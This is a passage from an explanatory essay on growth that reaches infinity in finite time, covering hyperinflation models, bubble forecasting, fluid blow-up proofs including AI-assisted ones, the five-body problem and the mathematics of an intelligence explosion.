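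The July figure, the most famous of them, is partly artificial. In January Hungary had introduced a second unit, the tax pengő, and the finance ministry announced its value in ordinary pengős each day. By mid-July people were paying in tax pengős, and statisticians had stopped recording prices in ordinary ones. Instead, they multiplied tax-pengő prices by the official rate. The ministry was arbitrarily cutting the ordinary pengő to about a third of its value every day, which alone would make the calculated prices double every 15 hours.

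*Measuring the Inflation of Parallel Currencies* had already argued that a fair measure must include both currencies. When Danyi weighted the two by the value of notes in circulation, July's inflation came to 439 million percent, which means prices doubled every 33 hours.

By that measure, Zimbabwe's inflation in 2008 was worse, though it built up more slowly. At the end of 2005, prices had risen by 600% in a year, a doubling about every four months. By June 2007 the yearly figure was 7,251%, or a doubling every two months. In *The Hyperinflation Table* (2012), Hanke and Krus put the peak in mid-November 2008, when prices doubled every 24.7 hours. They had to infer this from the shares of a company that traded in both Harare and London, because official figures had stopped.

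### How expected inflation raises prices

After the Second World War, Hungary had lost half of its industrial capacity and owed $300 million in reparations. According to *The Dynamics of the Hungarian Hyperinflation, 1945-6* (Grossman and Horváth, 2000), taxes and other ordinary revenue could cover less than a tenth of what the government needed, so it printed the rest. Grossman and Horváth argue that the government, in which Horváth had a role, also used inflation deliberately to revive industry, by lending firms new money that they could repay in almost worthless notes.

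Printing money raises prices. If people come to expect prices to double in ten days, they spend their wages at once, because cash kept that long would lose half its value. The same notes then change hands more often, which pushes prices up even if the government prints no more. People see this rise and expect even faster inflation.

Inflation also reduces the real value of taxes, since people pay them some time after the state sets the amount. If prices double every ten days, a tax bill paid after 30 days is worth an eighth of its original value. The state then has to print more money to cover the same costs. Hungary created the tax pengő to prevent this loss, but from April 1946 the ministry published a smaller price rise than its statisticians had measured. Danyi thinks the resulting loss of trust did much to speed up inflation in June and July.

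The economist Phillip Cagan turned the part of this loop that runs through expectations into a model in 1956. Let M be the amount of money, P the price level and E the inflation that people expect. Cagan assumed that people hold less purchasing power in cash when they expect more inflation:

ln(M/P) = c − αE

Here c is a constant and α measures how strongly people react. He also assumed that they correct their expectations gradually. If actual inflation is π, then

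dE/dt = β(π − E)

where β is the speed of the correction. Suppose that the state increases the money supply at a constant rate μ. Combining the two equations gives

dE/dt = β(μ − E)/(1 − αβ)

If αβ is less than one, expected inflation moves towards μ and stays there, so prices grow exponentially at the rate of printing. If αβ is greater than one, any expectation above μ keeps rising, because an extra percentage point of expected inflation makes people spend enough cash to raise prices by about α percent. That raises expected inflation by αβ points, which is more than the original one.

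For example, suppose α is 5 months. If β is 0.1 per month, αβ is 0.5 and inflation stabilizes. If β is 0.3 per month, αβ is 1.5, and the gap between expected inflation and μ doubles about every five weeks, even though money growth does not speed up. Inflation then grows exponentially, so the price level grows double-exponentially but stays finite at every date.

Cagan estimated αβ for seven hyperinflations. It was slightly above one for Germany and Russia after the First World War, and about 0.55 for Hungary in 1945–46. If the Hungarian estimate is right, expectations alone did not make inflation accelerate there, and money printing had to speed up too.

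The model also explains why a state would print money at an accelerating rate. A state that prints at a steady rate μ gains purchasing power equal to μ times M/P, which is greatest when μ is 1/α. Cagan's α for Hungary was about 3.6 months, which puts the maximum at inflation of about 32% a month. Inflation was higher than that in every month in the table. Above that rate, people cut their cash holdings so much that faster printing brings in less. A state that needs more than the maximum can get it only while expectations lag behind actual inflation, so it has to keep printing faster.

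Mizuno, Takayasu and Takayasu (2002) leave money printing out of their model in *The mechanism of double exponential growth in hyper-inflation*. They point to Austria in the early 1920s, where prices stabilised while the central bank was still issuing too much money. But Austria had by then arranged a foreign loan and promised to balance its budget, so people had a reason to expect the printing to stop. The example shows that expectations matter and that they depend on the state's finances.

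### Double-exponential or singular

Mizuno and colleagues assume that people multiply the latest growth rate of prices by a constant B to predict the next one. Prices grow exponentially if B is one, and double-exponentially if B is above one, because the growth rate itself then grows exponentially. In Hungary, the price of a dollar grew exponentially from July 1945 until early February 1946 and double-exponentially after that. Their estimate of B implies that the growth rate rose by a factor of about 1.6 a month, so the doubling time fell by nearly 40% a month. They found six other cases of double-exponential growth, including Germany.

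A year later, Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou, in *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* (2003), proposed that people overreact more strongly the higher inflation gets. The growth rate r of prices then follows

dr/dt = ar^γ

with γ above one, and becomes infinite at a finite date. If γ is less than two, the price level becomes infinite on the same date. If it is more than two, the price level stays finite while its growth rate becomes infinite. For Hungary γ was about 1.5 and the date was 3 September 1946, five weeks after the forint replaced the pengő.

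The two curves are almost the same over most of the record, and Sornette and colleagues say that they can be told apart only near the singularity. With their constants for Hungary, prices should double every 17 or 18 hours in mid-July. If the pengő had survived, prices on their curve would have doubled every two and a half hours by mid-August and every four minutes by 31 August. On a double-exponential starting from the same point in July, they would have doubled every 10 or 11 hours by mid-August and every eight hours by 31 August. Price records from August 1946 could easily have settled the question, but nothing was priced in pengő by then.

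The earlier months give a weaker test. On a double-exponential curve the doubling time falls by the same factor each month, while on the singular curve the factor grows. In the table, the doubling time fell by a factor of 2.0 from April to May, 2.2 from May to June and 3.2 from June to July. That favours the singular curve, but the last factor depends on the ministry's arbitrary rate. Without it, the difference between 2.0 and 2.2 is too small to tell the two curves apart.

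The evidence from other countries is also inconclusive. When Sornette and colleagues fitted only the second half of each record, the estimated dates for Hungary and Germany hardly changed, but Bolivia's moved by a few years. For Brazil, Israel and Nicaragua, the method gave unrealistic dates between 2020 and 2080. The researchers suggest that inflation in these countries was already levelling off by the end of the data. That may be true, but the law is hard to refute if poor fits can be explained by growth levelling off.

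A forecast made in advance is a better test. Szybisz and Szybisz (2008), in *Finite-time singularity in the evolution of hyperinflation episodes*, fitted the singular curve to Zimbabwe's prices up to 2007 and put the singularity in mid-2009, give or take nine months. The hyperinflation ended in mid-November 2008, just inside that margin. But the curve predicted far too little inflation. It had prices rising by about 5 million percent over all of 2008, whereas at the November peak they were rising by 80 billion percent a month.

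People cannot react instantly, even if the singular equation describes how they react. Sornette and colleagues note that their equation has no singularity if people revise their expectations at fixed intervals. Prices then grow faster than double-exponentially but remain finite at every date. In Hungary, the official index came out once a day, and in the last weeks it was badly out of date by the time people read it.

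### What an infinite price level means

If the price level is P, one pengő buys an amount of goods proportional to 1/P. An infinite price level is therefore a harmless kind of infinity. It means only that 1/P has reached zero and the money buys nothing, and the amount of bread in the shops can stay the same throughout.

The last pengő note became worthless in less than a week. The central bank issued it on 11 July 1946. It was the largest note, for 10²⁰ pengős, and could buy eight copies of the newspaper *Népszava*. On 17 July a newspaper would have cost 50 of these notes and a kilogram of bread 432. Danyi dates the end of the pengő to that day because its notes no longer bought anything. People used tax pengős, dollars and gold instead, or bartered.

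When the Hungarian government fixed the exchange rate at 4 × 10²⁹ pengős to one forint, all existing pengő notes were together worth about a ten-thousandth of a forint. The notes were worthless in shops, although their official value never reached zero.

Prices in pengős were finite as long as anyone quoted them, and then sellers stopped accepting the notes, so the pengő did not follow either curve to its end. Money can go from being worth a little to being worth nothing in a day, because its value depends on other people's willingness to take it. Yugoslavia's farmers likewise refused dinars in the early 1990s and sold their food for German marks.

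### Asset bubbles

The price of a share cannot become infinite unless the currency also collapses, because buyers have only so much money. The best-known singular model of bubbles avoids this problem by keeping the price finite while its growth rate becomes infinite.

Sornette and Johansen developed this model, the log-periodic power law, in the 1990s. Traders imitate one another, so a rising price attracts buyers who push it higher. As more of them come to depend on one another's decisions, a crash becomes more likely, and those who stay in the market want faster gains to make up for the risk. In *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025), the price p has the form

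ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

The date t_c is the theoretical end of the bubble, and A is the logarithm of the price on that date. In the second term, B is negative and m lies between zero and one, so the price climbs ever more steeply towards its final value. If m is 0.5, half of the remaining rise in ln p comes in the last quarter of the remaining time.

The third term adds waves around this path, which represent alternating optimism and doubt. C sets their size, φ their position and ω their frequency. The waves get shorter as t_c approaches. If ω is 9, each wave is half as long as the one before, so peaks might come 80, 40, 20 and 10 weeks before t_c.

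The date t_c is only the most likely time for a crash. The crash can come earlier, or the bubble can deflate without one. This makes the model hard to test, because a forecaster can count several outcomes as successes.

The model's public forecasts have had mixed results. In July 2009 Sornette's group predicted that the bubble in Chinese shares would most likely end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than 20% by the end of the month. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou had used a version for falling markets to predict a severe decline in American shares, lasting into the first half of 2004, but the S&P 500 rose by about 26% in 2003.

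Systematic tests support the model less than its best single forecasts do. David Brée and Nathan Joseph fitted it to the run-up to 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. The constants fell within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had given as typical of bubbles for only seven of the crashes. In a separate study, Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano found that changing t_c hardly affects how well the curve fits, as long as the other constants change with it. The model therefore gives a poor estimate of t_c, which is the number a forecaster wants.

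Because the curve has seven adjustable constants, it can also fit prices that follow no such law. A price is a running total of many small changes, and even random changes add up to slow swings that can look like one or two log-periodic waves. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tested the method on simulated networks instead of markets. The method gave accurate early forecasts when the failures had log-periodic waves, but the curve could also fit closely when there were none, and so give false confidence. The study recommends checking for distinct waves in the data before trusting a forecast.

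*Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) is more optimistic. It applies the model to the Tehran stock market, which is largely closed to foreign investors, and cites earlier studies in which a carefully fitted model gave useful warnings. But the Tehran bubbles of 2020 and 2023 had ended before the study appeared, and fitting a known crash is much easier than predicting one. A fair test would require publishing every forecast in advance, including those for markets that never crash, and comparing the results with a simple rule, such as expecting a fall after any unusually fast rise.

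## Fluids and orbits whose equations reach infinity

Nobody knows the exact laws behind populations or prices, so a fitted curve that reaches infinity may be the wrong curve. The equations for fluids and orbiting bodies are much better established. They apply Newton's laws, and engineers and astronomers rely on them every day. Yet mathematicians have proved that some solutions of these equations reach infinity in finite time.

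### What the fluid equations say

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity, and f is any outside force per unit of mass. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a parcel of fluid. Its second term accounts for the parcel moving to places where the velocity is different. On the right, in addition to f, pressure pushes the parcel towards lower pressure, and viscosity pulls its velocity towards the average of its neighbours'. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, so a parcel that gets thinner in one direction must get longer in another. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction.

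A solution blows up if the velocity or its gradient grows without limit somewhere in the fluid within a finite time. The gradient is the change in velocity per unit of distance, so it can become infinite while the velocity stays finite.

The feedback that might cause this involves the vorticity ω, which is twice the rate at which a parcel spins. In the Euler equations without an outside force, it follows

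∂ω/∂t + (u · ∇)ω = (ω · ∇)u

The right side describes stretching. When the flow stretches a parcel along its axis of spin, the parcel gets thinner and spins faster, as skaters do when they pull in their arms. If the rate of stretching were proportional to the vorticity ω, the vorticity would follow dω/dt = kω² and become infinite in finite time. But the rate of stretching depends on the whole surrounding flow, which can also squash the parcel and slow its spin. In a two-dimensional flow, every axis of spin points out of the plane, so the flow cannot stretch parcels along their axes and the vorticity does not blow up.

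A smooth Euler flow can break down at time T only if the integral of its maximum vorticity over time up to T is infinite. Vorticity growing in proportion to 1/(T − t) is just fast enough, but 1/√(T − t) is too slow. *On putative self-similarity for incompressible 3D Euler* (2026) considers flows whose vorticity grows at the first rate and that keep their shape as they shrink. If their width is proportional to (T − t)^γ, their speed is proportional to (T − t)^(γ−1) and their kinetic energy to (T − t)^(5γ−2). Since the energy cannot grow without limit, γ must be at least 2/5.

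### Stretching against viscosity

Viscosity evens out differences in velocity, fastest over short distances. Across a distance ℓ, this takes about ℓ²/ν. In water, that is about a second for a swirl one millimetre wide and a microsecond for one a thousandth as wide. Fluid moving at speed U crosses the swirl in ℓ/U. For the fluid to keep crossing a shrinking vortex before viscosity smooths it out, its speed must therefore at least roughly double each time the vortex's width halves.

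Limited energy does not prevent this. When a vortex halves its width and doubles its speed, its volume falls by a factor of eight and its energy per kilogram rises by a factor of four, so its total energy halves. A vortex can therefore keep speeding up with less and less energy, unlike a thermal explosion, which stops when its fuel runs out.

In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014), the mathematician Terence Tao replaced the term (u · ∇)u and its pressure with an averaged version that conserves energy in the same way. He proved that solutions of the altered equation can blow up in finite time. Proving that the real equation never blows up would therefore take more than energy conservation.

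Tao also suggested making the real equation blow up by building a machine out of fluid that makes a smaller copy of itself and passes all its energy to the copy (recounted in an online discussion by Taucher and Rute, 2025). If each machine is half the size of the last and its parts move twice as fast, each generation takes a quarter as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3, times as long as the first. The generation time can shrink toward zero because a fluid in the equations has no smallest part, whereas animals have a minimum generation time.

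### Blow-up with an outside force

On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in finite time while its energy stays bounded. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents (programs that work on a task by themselves) found the proof together, 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, said that the problem had "apparently been settled".

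The solution is a vortex in which fluid spirals in towards an axis, speeding up as it approaches, and leaves along the axis in both directions. In OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the radius of the core is proportional to τ^(1/2) and the speed to τ^(−1/2−h), where τ is the time left before blowup and h is a constant below 0.01. When the time left has fallen by a factor of a million, the core is 1,000 times thinner, moves a little over 1,000 times as fast and has about a thousandth of the energy. Viscosity carries spin outwards, but the rates of this effect and of the inward flow both grow in proportion to 1/τ, so viscosity never overtakes the inflow.

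Any incompressible flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations if the force f is defined as whatever makes them balance. For most flows that blow up, that force is also infinite. It would be infinite in a ring around the core of OpenAI's vortex, so the agents added ripples there. The ripples draw energy from the surrounding flow, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the force, leaving it smooth.

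In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls the use of a force a controversial loophole, though it seems to satisfy the rules of the prize. The force does not create the infinity directly, since a bounded force can give a lone particle only a finite speed in a finite time. But it is so precisely tuned that it would never act on a fluid by chance.

Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. A mismatch would matter to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, but it would not undermine the theorem that Lean checked, as long as the theorem's formal statement, which is far shorter than the proof, correctly expresses the intended claim.

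### Waves on top of waves

At about the same time, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published related proofs for three simpler equations, also with heavy use of AI. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) lists them as the three-dimensional Euler equations, an equation for flow through porous material, and the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids whose density varies slightly. All three proofs use a smooth outside force.

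They build on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who construct the flow in stages. Each stage adds a weak ripple, much finer than anything already in the flow. The existing flow amplifies this ripple until the ripple dominates and begins to amplify a still finer one. A ripple's velocity gradient is proportional to its speed divided by its wavelength, so a ripple with a tenth of the last one's speed and a hundredth of its wavelength has a gradient ten times as steep.

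Tao (2026) notes that the amplification within each stage is only exponential. The gradient still becomes infinite in finite time because the stages get shorter and infinitely many of them fit into that time, as with Roodman's endless series of economic growth modes. The Euler equations always allow a finer scale for the next stage.

OpenAI's agents had meanwhile proved blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours, and their success led OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation* also adds ever finer waves, but because no force acts on the fluid after the start, the seeds of all the waves must be present in the initial flow. The agents made successive seeds shrink so quickly that their infinite sum is still smooth.

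### Blow-up without a force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. They and Matei Coiculescu also published a proof of blow-up for the unforced Euler equations, written for human readers and checked in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the Navier–Stokes strategy as one mathematicians had expected might work.

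The proof starts from a flow that is nearly "discretely self-similar". A discretely self-similar flow returns to its original pattern at a smaller size after each cycle. If a cycle halves the size, then under the Navier–Stokes equations the speed must double and the next cycle must take a quarter of the time, as in Tao's self-copying machine. A film that kept zooming in and slowing down to match would show the same cycle repeating forever, and a computer can search for a repeating pattern.

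The computer finds only an approximate pattern, so the second part of the proof shows that an exact one exists nearby. The same reasoning works for a simple equation such as x² = 2. The guess 1.414 gives 1.999396, which is too low by about 0.0006. Near that guess, x² rises at least 2.8 times as fast as x, so an exact solution must lie within 0.0003 of the guess. For a fluid, the unknown is an entire flow instead of a number, and the hard part is to show that small errors in the pattern can't cause large ones elsewhere.

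The Lean version has about 600,000 lines. It assumes that a suitable numerical pattern exists, according to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026). A separate calculation covers that assumption using interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on every number so that rounding errors can't spoil the result. As of 21 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the pattern or this calculation. Until they do, others can check that such a pattern leads to blow-up, but not that the pattern exists.

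### Why water does not reach infinite speed

These proofs concern an ideal fluid that is continuous at every scale and cannot be compressed. OpenAI says that a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so modelling it beyond the breakdown would mean following each particle. In water, the equations would fail in other ways well before the vortex shrank to the size of a molecule.

Suppose a vortex in water shrinks while its speed times its radius stays at 10⁻⁴ square metres per second, which is 100 times the viscosity. This product also stays almost constant in OpenAI's vortex, but the factor of 100 is only an example. The table shows what would happen to such a vortex at normal air pressure.

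| Radius | Speed | What the equations leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres | 10 m/s | Pressure in the core falls to about zero, and bubbles of vapour form |
| 67 nanometres | 1,500 m/s | The flow reaches the speed of sound in water, so the density changes greatly |
| 0.3 nanometres | 330 km/s | The vortex is as small as a single molecule |

In real water, bubbles form before the motion can become infinitely fast, because fast-turning water lowers the pressure, as it does behind ship propellers. In the incompressible equations only differences in pressure matter, so the pressure can fall without limit and no bubbles form.

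The usual equations also treat viscosity as a constant, but water gets much less viscous as it warms up. Water moving at 1,500 metres per second has enough kinetic energy to warm itself by about 270 degrees if viscosity stops it. The proofs therefore show that nothing in the incompressible equations prevents a singularity, not that a real fluid would come close to one.

### A drop that breaks off

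A dripping tap comes closer to a fluid singularity than any observed vortex. Before a drop falls, a thin neck of water connects it to the tap. Surface tension squeezes the neck with a pressure inversely proportional to its radius, so water is forced out faster as the neck thins.

Once the neck is much thinner than the drop, the size of the tap no longer matters. If viscosity is negligible, the radius r can depend only on the surface tension γ, the density ρ and the time τ left until the neck breaks. The only way to combine these into a length gives

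r ≈ 0.7 (γ/ρ)^(1/3) τ^(2/3)

where the factor of 0.7 comes from solving the full equations. For water, the radius is about 0.3 millimetres one millisecond before the break and 3 micrometres one microsecond before it. At the break the radius is zero, while the curvature 1/r, the pressure and the speed of the water are all infinite.

Jens Eggers showed in 1993 that viscosity must become important once the neck is thin enough. Its radius then shrinks at a steady speed, about two metres per second in water, and still reaches zero.

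High-speed cameras can follow the neck down to about a micrometre. To follow it to smaller sizes, Burton, Rutledge and Taborek measured the electrical resistance of mercury as it pinched off. They reported in *Fluid Pinch-Off Dynamics at Nanometer Length Scales* (2004) that the two-thirds law held down to nanometre scales. According to the law, a mercury neck has a radius of about 23 nanometres one nanosecond before it breaks.

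At still smaller sizes, the random motion of molecules matters. When Moseler and Landman simulated the individual molecules of a propane jet six nanometres wide in 2000, the neck ended as two cones meeting tip to tip, instead of the long thread that the smooth equations predict. The neck thins to the width of one molecule and then breaks, so its radius never shrinks continuously to zero and its curvature never becomes infinite. The singularity in the equations still corresponds to a real event, the separation of the drop, and gives its timing very accurately.

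### Five bodies that fly to infinity

Newton's law of gravity has a different kind of singularity, in which bodies travel infinitely far in finite time without colliding. Paul Painlevé proved in the 1890s that three bodies can't do this, but suspected that more bodies could. Zhihong Xia proved in 1992 that five can.

Four of Xia's five bodies form two pairs, far apart. The bodies in each pair orbit each other on long, narrow paths at right angles to the line between the pairs. A lighter fifth body moves back and forth along that line. It passes through the middle of a pair just before the pair's two bodies come closest together. Their pull then throws it back towards the other pair, and the recoil pushes the two pairs farther apart. The energy comes from the orbit of the pair that threw it, which gets tighter.

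The fifth body has farther to go on each trip but moves so much faster that each trip takes less time than the last. Suppose each trip is twice as long as the one before and takes half the time. If the first takes a year, infinitely many trips take two years in total, and by then both pairs are infinitely far away.

In this example the fifth body's speed quadruples on every trip, so its kinetic energy must increase 16-fold. The energy a pair can release is inversely proportional to the distance between its bodies, so the distance must shrink by a factor of about 16 each time. After ten trips, a pair that started as far apart as the Earth and the Sun would be about 14 centimetres apart, which is possible only if the bodies are points.

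Giving the bodies any size at all removes the infinity. For example, the centres of five spheres, each with the mass and radius of the Sun, can't come closer than two radii without a collision, so each of the ten pairs can release only a limited amount of energy. If the system's total energy were zero and one body somehow received everything the ten pairs could release, it would move at about 1,400 kilometres per second and travel about 44 billion kilometres in a year.

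Point masses would still need unlimited speed, since a body with a limited speed covers only a finite distance in a finite time. Newton's equations allow this because they don't limit speed to the speed of light. The fifth body also has to arrive at the right moment on each of infinitely many trips, so almost any small disturbance would end the sequence.

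## Machines that speed up their own design

Tao's fluid machine builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which builds an even faster one, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Computers that design better computers might follow the same pattern. Whether they could reach infinity depends more on how short a generation can become than on how much each generation gains.

### Good's argument and Solomonoff's equations

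In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

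His argument leaves open how much better each machine is than the one before and how long it takes to build. If the first redesign adds 1 unit of ability, the next 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, the machines improve forever but never gain more than 2 units in total.

Two decades later, Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the idea into equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines of equal ability, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Then

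dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = kc

The first equation adds machine researchers by buying computers, where R is the rate of spending. The second makes the growth rate of x proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose k so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, roughly the trend at the time. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, it grows at a rate proportional to c², the same power that von Foerster and colleagues found for world population. If R is 1, meaning that a year's budget at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, c becomes infinite in less than five years. If R is 0.1, this takes about 11 years, and if R is 0.01, about 21. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes c take less than five times as long to become infinite.

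Solomonoff expected that by about 2025 the hardware for 10,000 human-level machines would cost $100 million, so spending $10 million a year would give an R of 0.1. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high", but thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

Ord gives a simpler version. Suppose doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work by researchers who think at human speed. Machines take over the research, and after two years they run twice as fast. They then finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the next in half a year. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years in total, so the machines become infinitely fast after four years.

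Both versions need machines to do the research. As long as people do it, faster computers help only a little. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers much older or much newer computers would change an 18-month doubling time by about a month.

### How fast the machines must speed up

The doublings in Ord's version are more than an infinity needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the least that would do. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers. If each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, then V = e^W. People who add knowledge at a steady pace make V grow exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then

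dW/dt = e^W

This is the simplified equation for a thermal explosion, with knowledge in place of temperature. W becomes infinite in finite time.

Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect, so he tried weaker relationships between speed and knowledge. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, perhaps because both the number of computers and the power of each one rise with knowledge, growth again reaches infinity in finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he narrowed the gap between these two cases to the series of logarithms in the first section, which begins with A log A.

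The same boundary applies to successive machines. Suppose the first takes two years to design its successor, and the nth machine works n times as fast as the first. The rounds of design then take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, … years. They start out like Ord's, but their sum grows without limit. About 80 rounds fit into the first ten years and about 12,000 into the first twenty, and the number remains finite at every date. If the nth machine is instead n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many rounds take a total of 3.3 years.

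The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed with this mathematics but expected growth to be slightly too slow to reach infinity in finite time. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he suggested that knowledge W grows at a rate proportional to W log W, where the logarithm represents a network effect. W then grows double-exponentially but remains finite at all times. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy.

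That objection also applies to his own curve, because double-exponential growth soon passes any limit set by finite resources. Finite resources are a reason to expect growth to stop, whichever curve it follows before then.

### Whether computing has accelerated

Kurzweil also argued that the history of computing already showed double-exponential growth. An earlier dispute shows how easily such claims go wrong. Ilkka Tuomi had questioned whether computing followed exponential trends. According to MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Kurzweil replied by comparing a computer he used in 1967 with a recent one that was 4,000 times as fast and cost $2,000 instead of several million. Comparing two computers gives an average growth rate but can't show whether the rate was constant, which was Tuomi's question.

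Longer records do show an acceleration. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray reported that computing performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that.

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested six series for data storage, data transmission and calculation, five of which began in the nineteenth century. It kept only the record-breaking technologies and rejected a constant growth rate in all six series. Three other curves fitted about equally well: a hyperbola, a double-exponential, and an exponential whose growth rate changed once. After a penalty for extra constants, the exponential with one change scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six, but the differences were too small to choose between them. The dates at which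 the hyperbolas became infinite were too uncertain to be useful.

The acceleration has not continued in later data. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the performance of AI chips much as Gray measured that of computers, by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300 chip offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, so the doubling time over that longer period was nearly the same. If growth had been hyperbolic or double-exponential, the doubling time would have fallen further below the one year that Gray found.

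The comparison isn't exact, since Gray counted whole computers and Epoch AI counts chips, but another measure gives a similar result. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that hardware speed grew 36% a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown faster, because buyers spend more each year. Even that growth has slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

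These records provide little evidence about machines that design machines, because people did most of the work behind the improvements. Doubling times could have shortened in the past because of a few changes of technology, such as the move from mechanical calculators to transistors, so the shortening is not evidence of a feedback loop.

### Why rounds matter

The equations of Solomonoff and Moravec assume that each improvement instantly helps with the next. Ord's analysis starts from the fact that real improvements come in rounds. Similarly, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the howl rises in steps. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. A round of AI research may take months or years.

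Suppose A would grow at a rate of A² per year if feedback were instant. Starting from 1, it would become infinite after one year. If feedback instead comes in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A, the successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is roughly double-exponential, but A is finite after any number of rounds.

In general, let round n take a time Tₙ and change A by a finite amount. Ord's theorem gives two conditions for A to pass every finite value by a finite date:

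- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
- the gains in A add up to infinity

Both conditions are necessary. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never gets past a fixed level. Together, the conditions are also sufficient. Because the gains add up to infinity, A passes any given value after a finite number of rounds, and all of those rounds end before the finite total time has passed. A therefore passes every finite value by then.

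Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the times have no finite total, so A is finite at every date. In another, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, yet A becomes infinite after about 100 years. After half that time, A has gained only about 70 over some 10³⁰ rounds, and by then each round lasts about 10⁻²³ seconds.

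The gains from each round therefore need not grow, which weakens one objection to Good. According to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the chess ratings of computers rose in a straight line for more than 30 years while their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If AI research works the same way, better researchers might produce only steady gains. Ratings may not be the right scale, but steady gains are enough to reach infinity in finite time if the rounds shorten fast enough. Harder problems could still prevent this by making each round longer.

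### Minimum times and fixed delays

If every round takes at least some fixed time, however short, the first condition fails and A cannot become infinite in finite time. Animal populations can grow at most exponentially, because there is a minimum time between births and litters have a limited size. The gain from a round of research has no such limit, so A can still grow super-exponentially, as in the series 1, 2, 6, 42.

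A doubling time that falls towards zero is a sign of super-exponential growth, but growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time also falls towards zero. In the fifth round of that series, A doubles about 11 times in a year, so its average doubling time is 34 days, and the doubling time falls towards zero in later rounds. Each generation still takes one year, so A remains finite.

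The result does not depend on dividing time into rounds. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the standard equation can't show the effect of a deployment lag, the time between making an improvement and putting it to use. Ord includes such a lag with the equation

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

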